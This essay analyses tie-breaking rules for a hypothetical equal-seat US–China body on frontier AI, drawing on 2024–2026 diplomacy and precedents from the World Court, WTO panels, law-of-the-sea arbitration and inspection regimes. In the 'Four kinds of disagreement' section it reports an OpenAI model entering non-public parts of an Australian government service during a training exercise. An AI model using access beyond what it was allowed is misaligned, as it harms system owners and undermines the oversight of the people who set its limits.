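# Breaking Ties in a US–China Body on Frontier AI

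## What a US–China AI body would decide, and why equal seats tie

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies build the strongest, and Chinese companies come second. Since 2024 the two governments have talked, with long gaps, about the dangers of these models, including weapons that act without a human order and help for people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks. The talks have produced a few statements of principle, a promise to warn each other of serious incidents, and a plan for more talks, but no body that can make decisions.

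If the United States and China ever set up a joint body on frontier AI, it would most likely give each government the same number of votes, since neither would readily join a body in which the other could outvote it. Votes would then tie whenever the two governments disagreed. A tie-breaker is a rule, agreed in advance, that turns a tie into a decision, or at least into a finding on which the sides have agreed to act. The main candidates are a default outcome that takes effect when the sides reach no decision, an umpire from a third country, a fact-finding panel with experts from both sides, a split of the subject matter that gives each side the last word on part of it, and a lottery. Whether any of these would suit two rival governments depends a good deal on what they disagree about.

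Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has fronted the American side of the talks, told a New York audience on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These topics are the body's likely agenda, and to act on them it would have to decide which tests a model must take and what level of performance triggers special rules (a capability threshold). It would also have to decide whether a particular model had crossed that threshold, whether the laboratory could still release it, and which accidents one government must report to the other.

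### Why more seats do not help

With *n* delegates from each state, the body has 2*n* votes, and a majority needs *n* + 1. If delegates vote as their governments tell them to, each side casts all *n* votes the same way, so a motion can receive 0, *n* or 2*n* votes. Only 2*n* is a majority, so a motion passes only if both governments support it. Each government therefore has a veto, even if the founding text doesn't mention one.

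The size of the body does not change this. A contested motion gets one of the two votes it needs if each side has one delegate, five of six if each has five, and fifty of fifty-one if each has fifty. In each case it is one vote short, and that vote would have to come from the other government.

Changing the voting threshold does not solve the problem either. A higher threshold, such as two-thirds, still requires votes from both governments. If exactly half the votes were enough, either government could pass any motion alone, so one could pass a motion to hold a model back while the other passed a motion to release it. A chair with a casting vote produces a majority only by making the seats unequal, since the state that holds the chair has *n* + 1 votes.

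Adding seats equally to both sides can make ties less likely if delegates sometimes defy their governments. Suppose State A tells its delegates to vote yes, State B tells its delegates to vote no, and each delegate independently has a 5% chance of defying instructions. The vote ties whenever the same number of delegates defy instructions on each side, which happens about 90% of the time with one delegate per side, 64% with five, and 19% with fifty. So a large committee of scientists who vote according to their own judgment might well reach decisions. Government delegates are less likely to defy instructions, because a government can recall a delegate who votes the wrong way, and on a question of national security it probably would. As the chance of defiance falls to zero, a tie becomes certain regardless of the committee's size.

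### What the two governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. A senior director of the National Security Council and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American delegation, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 analysis of which agencies on each side could run such talks. China sent the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, not its arms control department. The talks did not continue after the Biden administration. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because generalists ran the talks and no institution with both technical skill and authority over frontier models took part. That may be right, but the change of president could have ended the talks whoever ran them, and one case is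 not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

The firmest result of that period came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. A month earlier, the Biden administration had barred the use of AI to get around launch protocols. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted that China had resisted a public declaration until the Lima meeting. Twenty months after that meeting, Asia Society still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The agreement needs no joint body because each state made a promise about its own chain of command, which left nothing further for them to decide together.

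The current round of talks dates back to President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Asia Society observed in July that Washington had issued no matching statement. Later that month, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China was willing to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI. In the remarks reported in Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026), he did not say what the consensus was.

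The United States proposed the warning channel at talks in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. Bessent suggested to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a line of communication, not as a treaty of any kind, Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, added that export controls on AI chips were outside the talks. Beijing has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than anything else, so the two sides disagreed about what to discuss before they had set an agenda. Ng noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that the dispute over the controls was still unresolved after the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November.

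Within a week of the Manhattan talks, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a staff report on ChinaTechNews.com, prints both announcements, which match almost word for word. The dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and the channel is for "incidents". Both announcements mention a "next" exchange, due in or by November, which suggests that both governments counted the September talks as the first. China's foreign ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

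The public knows very little about how the channel would work. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that on the day of the announcement it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either government should do after an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The channel can still carry messages without a definition of an incident, but each government would have to decide for itself when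 it is obliged to send one.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and listed this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The promise is broader than the one from Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, and neither government has explained how it will work in practice, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump was vaguer still in an NBC interview. He said the leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*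 (2026).

It is unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had announced no separate date for the session, and the summit reports in AsiaOne, BigGo Finance and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) mention no separate meeting of officials. The governments may regard the summit itself as the session, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. None of the three reports describes a test, threshold or procedure that the two sides agreed on. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

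### Where the American and Chinese accounts part

Some differences between the two governments' accounts are trivial ("by November" versus "in November"), but others would matter to anyone who had to apply the text.

The plainest difference between the two governments' texts is what they call the subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and the White House announcement refers to "SI incidents". China's State Council wrote "AI incidents" in the parallel sentence, and *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, uses "AI" throughout. The difference may only reflect Trump's dislike of the older term, but "super intelligence" could also mean something narrower than AI in general. If a fairly ordinary model helped someone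 disrupt a port, a Chinese official could call that an AI incident while an American official denied that it was an SI incident, and each could cite their own government's text.

The agendas differ too. Bessent wanted to discuss checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary of the September agreement lists neither, according to EconoTimes. In the Chinese readout of the September talks, Xi instead talked about continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI, Stan reports in *'Always under human control'* (2026). Although these topics could fit under one heading, testing a model before release restrains the laboratory that made it, while preventing misuse mostly restrains other people.

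The gap is wider on Shenzhen. The military agreement comes from Bessent's account. In EconoTimes' summary of the Chinese foreign ministry's version, Xi called on the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The summary describes no particular safety mechanism and doesn't specifically mention military decisions. A third party ruling on the agreement would therefore first have to establish what it was, though the difference doesn't show that China rejects what Bessent described.

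### Why none of this amounts to a power to decide

The dialogue is for exchanging views, and the channel is for passing messages. The Lima and Shenzhen understandings concern what each state does with its own forces. No official account of any of these arrangements mentions a vote or a duty to accept an answer that one side dislikes. The Board of Trade, which the two governments started in the same months, deals with tariffs.

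The officials involved would also struggle to use such a power if they had it. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" on both sides, where the people who know how to test a frontier model are not the people who can give orders about it. The main US technical evaluator, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary arrangements with the companies and has no say over release. An executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of voluntary access before developers release certain powerful models. China spreads the work over ministries, security services and a network of technical institutes, and has no evaluator of frontier risks with clear authority. An American delegate who agreed to hold back an American model would have to find someone at home with the authority to do it, and a Chinese delegate might have to do the same,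 for somewhat different reasons.

The benchmark that determines which models the June order covers is classified, because officials fear that a public threshold would reveal what they know about cyber operations. This secrecy is especially awkward for a joint body, where an American delegate could claim that a Chinese model had crossed the threshold but be unable to show what the threshold was.

There is also little political will for an equal-seat body with real powers, which remains a rather distant proposal. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes. A joint body with power over releases would closely resemble such regulation, though it would bind only two countries. Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years to produce a modest arrangement: channels between technical experts, political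 oversight above them, and narrow confidence-building measures that begin with cybersecurity and biological misuse.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Two governments can disagree in at least four ways, and a tie-breaker that works for one kind of disagreement may be useless for another. A recent incident helps show the differences. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. According to EconoTimes, the company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the incident channel had been running at the time, China could have asked the United States about the case.

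They might disagree about whether the model reached patient records. This is a question of fact, and somebody with the logs and enough skill could probably answer it. The obstacle is access to the logs, which belong to one side's company and may reveal things about the model that the company and its government want to keep secret.

The two sides might also agree on what the logs show and still disagree about what a rule means. The company was American, the computers were Australian, and as far as OpenAI knows nobody lost any data, so an American official could argue that this was not a serious incident between Washington and Beijing. A Chinese official could reply that a model which gets into one government's systems may get into another's. More logs will not settle that, because the two governments have not said what they meant by "serious incident". The Shenzhen agreement has the same weakness.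 Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first version but might satisfy the second.

A third disagreement is about compliance, such as whether the United States warned China when it should have. The body would have to establish the facts (what happened, and when Washington learned of it) and interpret the rule (what Washington had to report, and how soon). But here one of the two governments is the accused, and it holds most of the evidence, has a reason to withhold it, and has half the votes. An equal-seat body is at its weakest in this case, because a state that has broken a rule can block the finding that it did so.

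Last, they might disagree about what is worth doing. Suppose both accept that the model got in, that this was a serious incident and that the United States reported it on time. China proposes that laboratories in both countries suspend exercises of this kind for six months. The United States thinks the delay would do more harm than it would prevent. Evidence, such as an estimate of how often these accidents occur, can inform this dispute but cannot settle it, because the two governments weigh safety, speed and advantage differently, and no expert has the standing to tell either what its priorities should be.

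In practice the four overlap. A model's score on a capability test depends on which tasks the testers set, which tools they let the model use, and how hard they work to get its best performance. If the agreement leaves those choices open, a dispute about whether the model has crossed a threshold is partly a dispute about what the agreement means. A government may also dispute the test when it simply wants its model on the market, because a technical objection sounds better than admitting that it doesn't want to wait.

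### An invented case

An example makes it easier to compare tie-breakers. Suppose State B's laboratory has finished a model. State A says the model crosses a capability threshold and wants its release held for 90 days. State B wants to release it now. A third option is restricted release, in which the laboratory offers the model only to, say, vetted customers.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
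|---|---|---|
| Hold for 90 days | 10 | 0 |
| Release now | 0 | 10 |
| Restricted release | 7 | 6 |

The numbers are illustrative and don't measure anything about the United States or China. Each state's best outcome is scored 10 and its worst 0. A's 7 for restricted release means A finds it exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the hold and a 30% chance of immediate release. B's 6 works the same way. The table doesn't establish that A's 10 is worth as much as B's 10, so adding the two columns requires care.

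If the body votes on the outcomes two at a time, every vote ties. A prefers a hold to restricted release, and restricted release to immediate release, while B ranks the three in the reverse order. Restricted release, the compromise, therefore never wins a vote, even though A would give up only 3 of its 10 points by moving to it from its favourite outcome, and B only 4. Votes record which of two outcomes a state prefers but not how strongly, so the body cannot register that both states could accept the compromise.

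All four kinds of disagreement could arise in this case. A and B may dispute the model's score on the agreed test. They may accept the score but dispute whether the threshold applies to the model alone or to the model together with the tools its customers would use. A may complain that B should have given notice before training ended. They may also disagree about whether the benefits of 90 days of extra testing outweigh the harm of the delay to B.

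The importance of that last dispute depends on whether the agreement says "must" or "may". If a model above the threshold *must* wait 90 days, then A and B already agreed when they signed that the wait is worthwhile, and they can only dispute the score, the meaning of the threshold and B's conduct. If the body *may* order a wait, A can win on all three of those points and still face a tied vote on whether to order it.

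## What each government has refused, and accepted, from outside judges and inspectors

An umpire or a fact-finding panel can break a tie only if both governments let someone else examine the question and then accept the answer. Neither government has faced that choice over a frontier model, but both have faced it over wars, sea boundaries, tariffs and company accounts. Each has refused to let outsiders rule on what it calls its security, but each has also accepted outside rulings or inspections, usually on terms it helped to write.

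### The United States and the World Court

The International Court of Justice in The Hague, often called the World Court, can hear a dispute between states only if they have consented. Two states can consent to a single case, or sign a treaty that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court. A state can also declare that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has made the same declaration. Lawyers call this compulsory jurisdiction, although no state has to accept it.

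The United States made such a declaration in August 1946. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had wanted to exclude disputes "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of the United States. According to *Connally Reservation Revisited and Hopefully Contained*, that would have changed nothing, because the Court would still have decided whether it had jurisdiction. Senator Tom Connally then added the words "as determined by the United States" on the Senate floor, which allowed the United States to end a case by announcing that its subject was domestic. Such a clause is called self-judging because the state invoking it decides whether it applies.

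The United States used the clause in the 1950s, when Switzerland sued over shares that the American government had seized during the Second World War and that the Swiss company Interhandel claimed to own. American lawyers told the Court that the sale of the shares was a domestic matter because the United States had determined that it was. The British judge Hersch Lauterpacht, in *Dissenting Opinion of Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* (1959), thought such a promise was not a legal promise, since the state that made it could decide afterwards whether it applied. The Court dismissed the case for a different reason and left that question open.

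The clause also worked against the United States, because declarations apply reciprocally and a state that it sued could invoke the American reservation. Bulgaria did this when the United States sued it over an Israeli airliner that Bulgarian fighters had shot down in 1955 with Americans on board, and the United States eventually dropped the case. Both Beijing and Washington could likewise use an escape clause in a US–China agreement.

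Nicaragua sued the United States on 9 April 1984 over American support for the contras, the rebels fighting its government, and over the mining of its ports. Three days earlier, the Reagan administration had tried to exclude for two years any disputes concerning Central America from the US declaration accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The Court rejected the American argument that it had no jurisdiction over the case. It ruled by eleven votes to five that Nicaragua had itself accepted compulsory jurisdiction, the point the American lawyers cared about most. On 18 January 1985 the United States told the Court that it would take no further part in the case.

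The Court continued the case without the United States. It heard a former CIA officer testify for Nicaragua, and in June 1986 it ruled largely in Nicaragua's favour. The International Court of Justice (1986) observed that a state that appears before a court normally accepts that it may lose, and that a state's absence cannot make a ruling invalid. That is correct as law, but the United States never paid the compensation it owed.

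American officials had more than one reason for leaving. Robinson (1985), the State Department's legal adviser, quoted the published reason, that the conflict was "an inherently political problem that is not appropriate for judicial resolution". He argued that the UN Charter leaves such questions to the Security Council. That would have moved the dispute from the Court to a body where the United States could veto any decision against it.

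Secrecy was another reason. A December 1984 draft of the withdrawal statement, in the files of John Roberts, then a White House lawyer, said that much of the evidence against Nicaragua came from sensitive intelligence (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, folder *Nicaragua's World Court Case/Nicaragua's ICJ Case*). It said the United States would not show that evidence in public or to a court with "two judges from Warsaw Pact nations", the Soviet Union's military alliance. The same objection would apply to a panel that could give advice but not issue orders, if a government did not trust its members with the intelligence.

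In October 1985 the United States ended its acceptance of the World Court's compulsory jurisdiction altogether. Abraham Sofaer, by then the legal adviser, called the 39 years since 1946 "an experiment that has not worked", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects 'Compulsory' World Court Jurisdiction* (1985). He pointed out that few countries had accepted compulsory jurisdiction, and that the Soviet Union and most of its allies never had.

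The withdrawal was limited, as the administration said it would still go to the Court when both parties agreed to or when a treaty required it. The 1984 draft praised one such case, in which Canada and the United States had asked five judges to draw their sea boundary in the Gulf of Maine. The two countries had chosen the question and had a large say in which judges heard it. *The Impact of the Nicaragua Case on the Court and Its Role* (2012) concluded that the Court had come through the affair fairly well, and that the worst damage was to American willingness to take part fully in settling disputes. Even so, the United States was still the Court's most active litigant.

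### The security exception in trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a stronger claim on its members than the World Court does, because every WTO member must accept its dispute panels. But its main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), has a security exception. Under Article XXI(b), nothing in the treaty prevents a member from taking action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The article then lists a few circumstances, including "time of war or other emergency in international relations".

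The dispute is over how much of the clause the words "which it considers" cover. On one reading they cover only what is necessary, so each government judges what its security needs, but a panel can check whether there was a war or an emergency. On the other reading they cover the whole clause, including the list, so a panel has nothing left to decide once a government invokes the exception. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) defended this broader reading in its *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2022), which calls the exception self-judging.

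In 2018 the first Trump administration imposed extra duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium under a law that allows tariffs for national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each challenged the duties at the WTO. On 9 December 2022 the panel in China's case found that the WTO's security exception did not cover the duties, because the United States had not imposed them in time of war or other international emergency (WTO 2022). The same day a USTR spokesperson replied that the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" how a member responds to threats to its security (USTR 2022). The spokesperson said the United States would keep the duties and would "not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels".

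The American legal position was less consistent than that reply. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) describes how the United States had also argued, near the end of the case, that there *was* an emergency, and how the other countries complained that the argument came so late. Lawyers often argue a fallback, so this doesn't prove that the main argument was insincere. But the United States was asking the panel to accept an answer to a question that, on the American view, no panel could hear.

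Twelve days later the United States lost a WTO case to Hong Kong. After an executive order ended Hong Kong's separate treatment under American law, goods made there had to be marked as coming from China. The panel concluded that the security exception was "not entirely self-judging" (WTO 2022, second report). USTR (2022) gave almost the same response as before and kept the marking rule.

The United States then gave notice that it would appeal the steel and aluminium reports. Appeals go to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had blocked new appointments for years. A panel report does not bind anyone while an appeal is pending, so the move put the cases on hold indefinitely, as *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports* explains. The United States could therefore avoid complying without defying a binding ruling.

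USTR also claimed that the United States had held this view of the exception for over 70 years. Johnson, in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, calls that "at best, a self-serving reinterpretation of history" and notes that the United States helped draft the original text in 1947. Recent administrations of both parties have taken the same position. The Trump administration imposed the duties, and the Biden administration defended them and rejected the rulings.

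### China on the other side of the argument

China and the other complainants in the steel case accepted that a government may act to protect its security, but argued that the exception was not fully self-judging and that a panel could review whether it applied. When the panel agreed, China called the ruling "objective and just", according to Third World Network. *Follow the WTO ruling*, a commentary by Lan (2022) in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, quoted the Chinese government's hope that the United States would respect the panel's decision.

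In the next ruling, in August 2023, a panel found that the tariffs China had imposed in retaliation for the steel duties also broke WTO rules. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* described this as the first American win in the series, after four losses. USTR (2023) said it was "pleased". China appealed to the same empty Appellate Body the following month.

The two cases differ in what the panels were judging, and they only partly support the conclusion that both governments like panels that agree with them. China had defended its tariffs under the rules on sudden surges of imports, so the 2023 panel was not judging a Chinese claim about security. In the steel case, China wanted a panel to review a US security claim. Its arguments there are therefore weak evidence of whether it would let a panel review a security claim of its own.

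### China and the law of the sea

China's refusal of the World Court's compulsory jurisdiction is older and simpler than the American one. The government that the Communists later overthrew accepted that jurisdiction in 1946. The People's Republic took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and in December 1972 it told the Secretary-General that it did not recognise the acceptance, according to the notes to the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*. It has never made a declaration of its own. The United States withdrew its acceptance after losing an argument before the Court, and neither country is among the 74 states whose acceptances the United Nations counts in that document.

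Outside judges were harder for China to avoid under the law of the sea, because it ratified the UN convention in 1996 and members must accept binding settlement of many disputes. According to the United Nations' *Declarations and statements*, Article 298 lets a state exclude disputes over sea boundaries and historic bays or titles, disputes over military activities and some kinds of law enforcement, and disputes that the Security Council is handling. China excluded all of these on 25 August 2006, in a declaration that WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reproduces in its treaty database.

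This declaration rules out binding decisions but not all outside involvement. If a new dispute over a sea boundary arises and negotiation fails, either side can still require conciliation. A commission then writes a report giving its conclusions and reasons, and the two sides must negotiate on the basis of it. They don't have to accept the conclusions, and the case can go to a court only if both agree. Neither side has to accept conciliation if the dispute also involves an unsettled claim to land or if it concerns military activities.

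The United States has never joined the convention. When it considered joining in 2007, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee proposed that each state should have "the exclusive right to determine" whether its own activities were military, with no review, according to a note in *The Impact of the Nicaragua Case on the Court and Its Role*. China's declaration has no such wording, so on paper the committee wanted more freedom from judges on military matters than China had claimed.

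The Philippines began an arbitration in January 2013 over China's claims and conduct in the South China Sea. China refused to take part and so gave up its say in choosing the arbitrators. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, each side names one of the five arbitrators, and the two sides choose the other three together. If a side does not cooperate, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea fills the empty places. The president at the time, Shunji Yanai, was Japanese. He appointed four of the five, and Chinese officials later cited his nationality as a reason to distrust the tribunal.

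China set out its legal case anyway, in the *Position Paper of the Government of the People's Republic of China* of December 2014. It argued that the real dispute was about who owned the islands, which the convention does not cover. Even if the dispute did concern the convention, China argued, it was part of drawing a sea boundary, which the 2006 declaration had excluded. China concluded that the tribunal "manifestly has no jurisdiction". It also argued that the Philippines had promised to settle these matters by negotiation, including in a 2002 declaration with other Southeast Asian states and China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated this argument in another paper on the dispute.

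The tribunal declined to rule on a standoff between Chinese and Philippine vessels at Second Thomas Shoal, because it considered that a military matter and military activities were excluded from its jurisdiction. It did rule on China's island-building, because China had always said that the work was not military. In a June 2016 statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2016) still said that the installations on the islands had nothing to do with "militarization". If the exclusion had been self-judging, China could have tried to invoke it anyway.

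In July 2016 the tribunal found that China had no historic rights to resources across most of the area it claimed. China declared the award null and void. Its foreign ministry added that China would not accept any form of third-party settlement or imposed solution in disputes over territory and sea boundaries.

These cases can plausibly be read in two ways. Large powers may refuse outside judgment on security whatever they have signed, or they may refuse judges who claim more power than the state believed it had granted. The Nicaragua and South China Sea cases fit both readings, because in each the losing government also had a serious argument that it had never consented. If the second reading is right, careful drafting could help, since a US–China agreement that named the exact question and the exact decider would leave less room to deny consent. The Gulf of Maine case offers some support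 for this, but no one saw that boundary as a threat to American security, so the case can't show that careful drafting would be enough.

### Where outsiders have been let in

Ordinary trade is the largest area in which both governments have accepted outside rulings. The United States has brought and defended more WTO cases than any other member. *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China* counts 47 cases that other members had brought against China, concerning 34 separate matters. Of the 27 matters that were over, China had settled 15 by agreement and carried out WTO rulings in the other 12. The United States was a complainant in 16 of the 20 finished cases that did not concern anti-dumping and similar duties. But the rulings China accepted were about tariffs, subsidies and regulations. The usual penalty for ignoring such a ruling is retaliatory tariffs, and WTO panels do not send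 inspectors into factories.

China has let American inspectors see sensitive papers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. For years China refused it full access to the auditors of Chinese companies, partly because their files might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would force those companies off American exchanges if China kept refusing. On 26 August 2022 the board signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry, and its inspectors began work in Hong Kong the next month. That December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time.

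The protocol covered accounting firms and their working papers for companies listed in the United States. It gave the board no general right to search the companies, and none to search the Chinese government. The board chose which firms and audits to examine, could see the papers without deletions and could interview the auditors. Inspectors could view some details, such as personal data, but not copy them. China's securities regulator stressed that the papers would pass through Chinese authorities and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. Each government could therefore describe the arrangement to its own public as a success.

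The agreement held because the board reviews its access each year, and if China withdrew it, the countdown to delisting Chinese companies would start again. China let in its rival's own regulator, with no neutral third country involved. That is surprising for a government that so often objects to outside interference, but it was protecting Chinese companies' access to American capital. It is much less clear what either government could offer the other in exchange for inspecting a frontier AI laboratory.

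Mediation commits governments to less than a binding ruling does. A mediator helps the parties reach an agreement but cannot impose one, and the parties must first consent to the mediation. In May 2025 China hosted a ceremony in Hong Kong at which more than 30 states signed a convention creating the International Organization for Mediation. China had promoted the project and signed the convention; the United States did not sign. China's support for the convention is good evidence that it likes this way of handling disputes, but not that it would follow an umpire's ruling.

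The United States and China both accepted international inspections on a security matter when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Inspectors check chemical plants and other sites that each government has declared, and they also watched the United States destroy its own stockpile. But both governments can reject individual inspectors in advance and shield unrelated secrets during a visit, and the member states, not the inspectors, decide what to do about a violation. A 1998 American law also allows the president to refuse an inspection if the president judges that it could threaten national security, whatever the treaty requires.

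### What the two governments say about authority over AI

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Trump also spoke against global regulation in Shenzhen. He had sounded different on biological weapons in his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, when he promised to help enforce the treaty banning them with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. But that proposal would not let anyone inspect American AI.

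The United States has also objected to a body that only advises. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI, which assesses evidence and cannot make rules. China voted in favour. The United States voted against, and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Washington might still accept a joint advisory panel with China, because it would have far more control there than in a UN body with members from dozens of countries.

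China talks about international AI governance much more warmly than the United States does. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its seat in Shanghai, and a Chinese action plan published at the same time supported a central role for the United Nations. The plan listed respect for national sovereignty among its principles. Neither proposal offered an outside body the power to inspect a Chinese laboratory or hold back a Chinese model, so supporting them committed China to little.

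Chinese scholars who favour cooperation are cautious about inspection too. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) of Tsinghua University expects transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities to remain hard in the near term, and counts verification among the obstacles. He sees more room for cooperation outside the military, such as on shared ways of classifying and assessing AI risks. This is one scholar's opinion, not a government promise, but it fits the record fairly well, since shared assessment methods would not commit either state to a verdict about a particular model.

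### Five tests for a tie-breaker

Five questions help to predict whether the two governments would tolerate a given tie-breaker.

**Is the outcome binding?** A government that dislikes a binding outcome must obey it, break the agreement or find a way out of the obligation. It can disagree with an advisory outcome without breaking the agreement. An outcome can also be partly binding. In conciliation under the law of the sea, for example, the parties must negotiate on the basis of the conciliators' report but need not adopt it.

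Canada and the United States helped to choose the judges who drew their boundary. China refused to take part in the South China Sea case, so a Japanese judge chose most of the tribunal. A good rule for choosing a tie-breaker has to give both sides a real say and still work when one of them refuses to use it, and those aims conflict.

**What secrets must a side show, and to whom?** In its 1984 draft, the United States objected to particular judges seeing intelligence. The audit protocol shows that a government may let rivals see sensitive papers when it knows which papers they will see, where, and who will be watching. For a frontier model, the secrets might include its weights (the numbers that make up the model), its training methods, or the American government's classified benchmark.

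A government can block the process by refusing to appoint anyone, staying away from hearings, or appealing to a body that cannot sit, or it can end its participation. Only some of these moves are lawful. The two governments may never both sign an agreement that has no exit, but an agreement they can leave freely may fail on the first important question. The audit protocol falls between these because China can stop cooperating, but its companies would suffer the consequences.

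**Does the question concern security, and who decides?** If each government can decide this alone, each can remove any question from the umpire. If the umpire decides, the governments have given an outsider the power that the United States refused to give WTO panels. They could instead agree on a closed list of questions in advance, so that neither has to argue about whether a question concerns security once a dispute has begun.

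| Precedent | Force of the outcome | Who chose the deciders or inspectors | Way out | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Maine boundary | Binding | The United States and Canada had a large say | None agreed once the case began | United States accepted |
| Nicaragua's case | Binding | UN members elected most of the judges | Stay away, with no effect on the ruling's validity | United States left after losing on jurisdiction |
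| Steel and aluminium tariffs | Binding unless appealed | The parties, or the WTO's head if they could not agree | Appeal to an empty body | United States argued its case, then rejected the report |
| South China Sea | Binding | An outside official, for four of five places | Stay away, with no effect on the award's validity | China refused throughout |
| Audit papers | Binding on audit firms | The American regulator | Stop cooperating, at the risk of delisting | China accepted under pressure |
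| Chemical inspections | Findings go to member states | An international organisation, subject to objections | American law lets the president refuse a visit | Both accepted |

No single column in the table explains the responses. The United States accepted a binding judgment on the Gulf of Maine, and both countries accepted chemical weapons inspectors. The governments refused when the outcome was binding, the dispute involved a claim about security or territory, and they had little control over who would decide. This pattern comes from six cases, all well known partly because of how they ended, so it is a reason to examine a design with these features closely but doesn't establish a law of state behaviour.

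### When even advice is too much

Some of these refusals, but not all, apply only to binding rulings. The Connally reservation, the American withdrawal of 1985 and China's message of 1972 all concerned jurisdiction to give binding judgments, and none of them stops either government from listening to an expert. China's 2006 declaration also leaves room for conciliation on some sea boundaries. In 1914 the two countries agreed to submit disputes to commissions of inquiry, whose reports would not bind them. If every refusal were limited to binding rulings, an equal-seat body could ask outsiders for advice on anything and keep the decisions for itself.

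Other refusals extend to non-binding processes. The United States holds that, under the WTO exception, security "cannot be reviewed" by panels, and an advisory panel would still be reviewing it. The secrecy objection of 1984 applies to anyone who asks for the evidence, whatever they do with it. China's statement of July 2016 rejected all third-party settlement of disputes over territory and sea boundaries, which on its plain wording includes conciliation. Governments may refuse to cooperate even when the question is technical, as India did when it refused to take part in proceedings before a neutral expert in its river dispute with Pakistan.

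In the hypothetical case, State B might let an outsider advise on whether its model crossed the agreed threshold if the outsider saw only the test results. If the outsider needed the model's weights or a classified benchmark, making the opinion advisory would not protect B's secrets. And if B could declare the model a security matter at any time, it might block the advice altogether.

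## What happens when nothing breaks the tie: vetoes, default outcomes and referral to leaders

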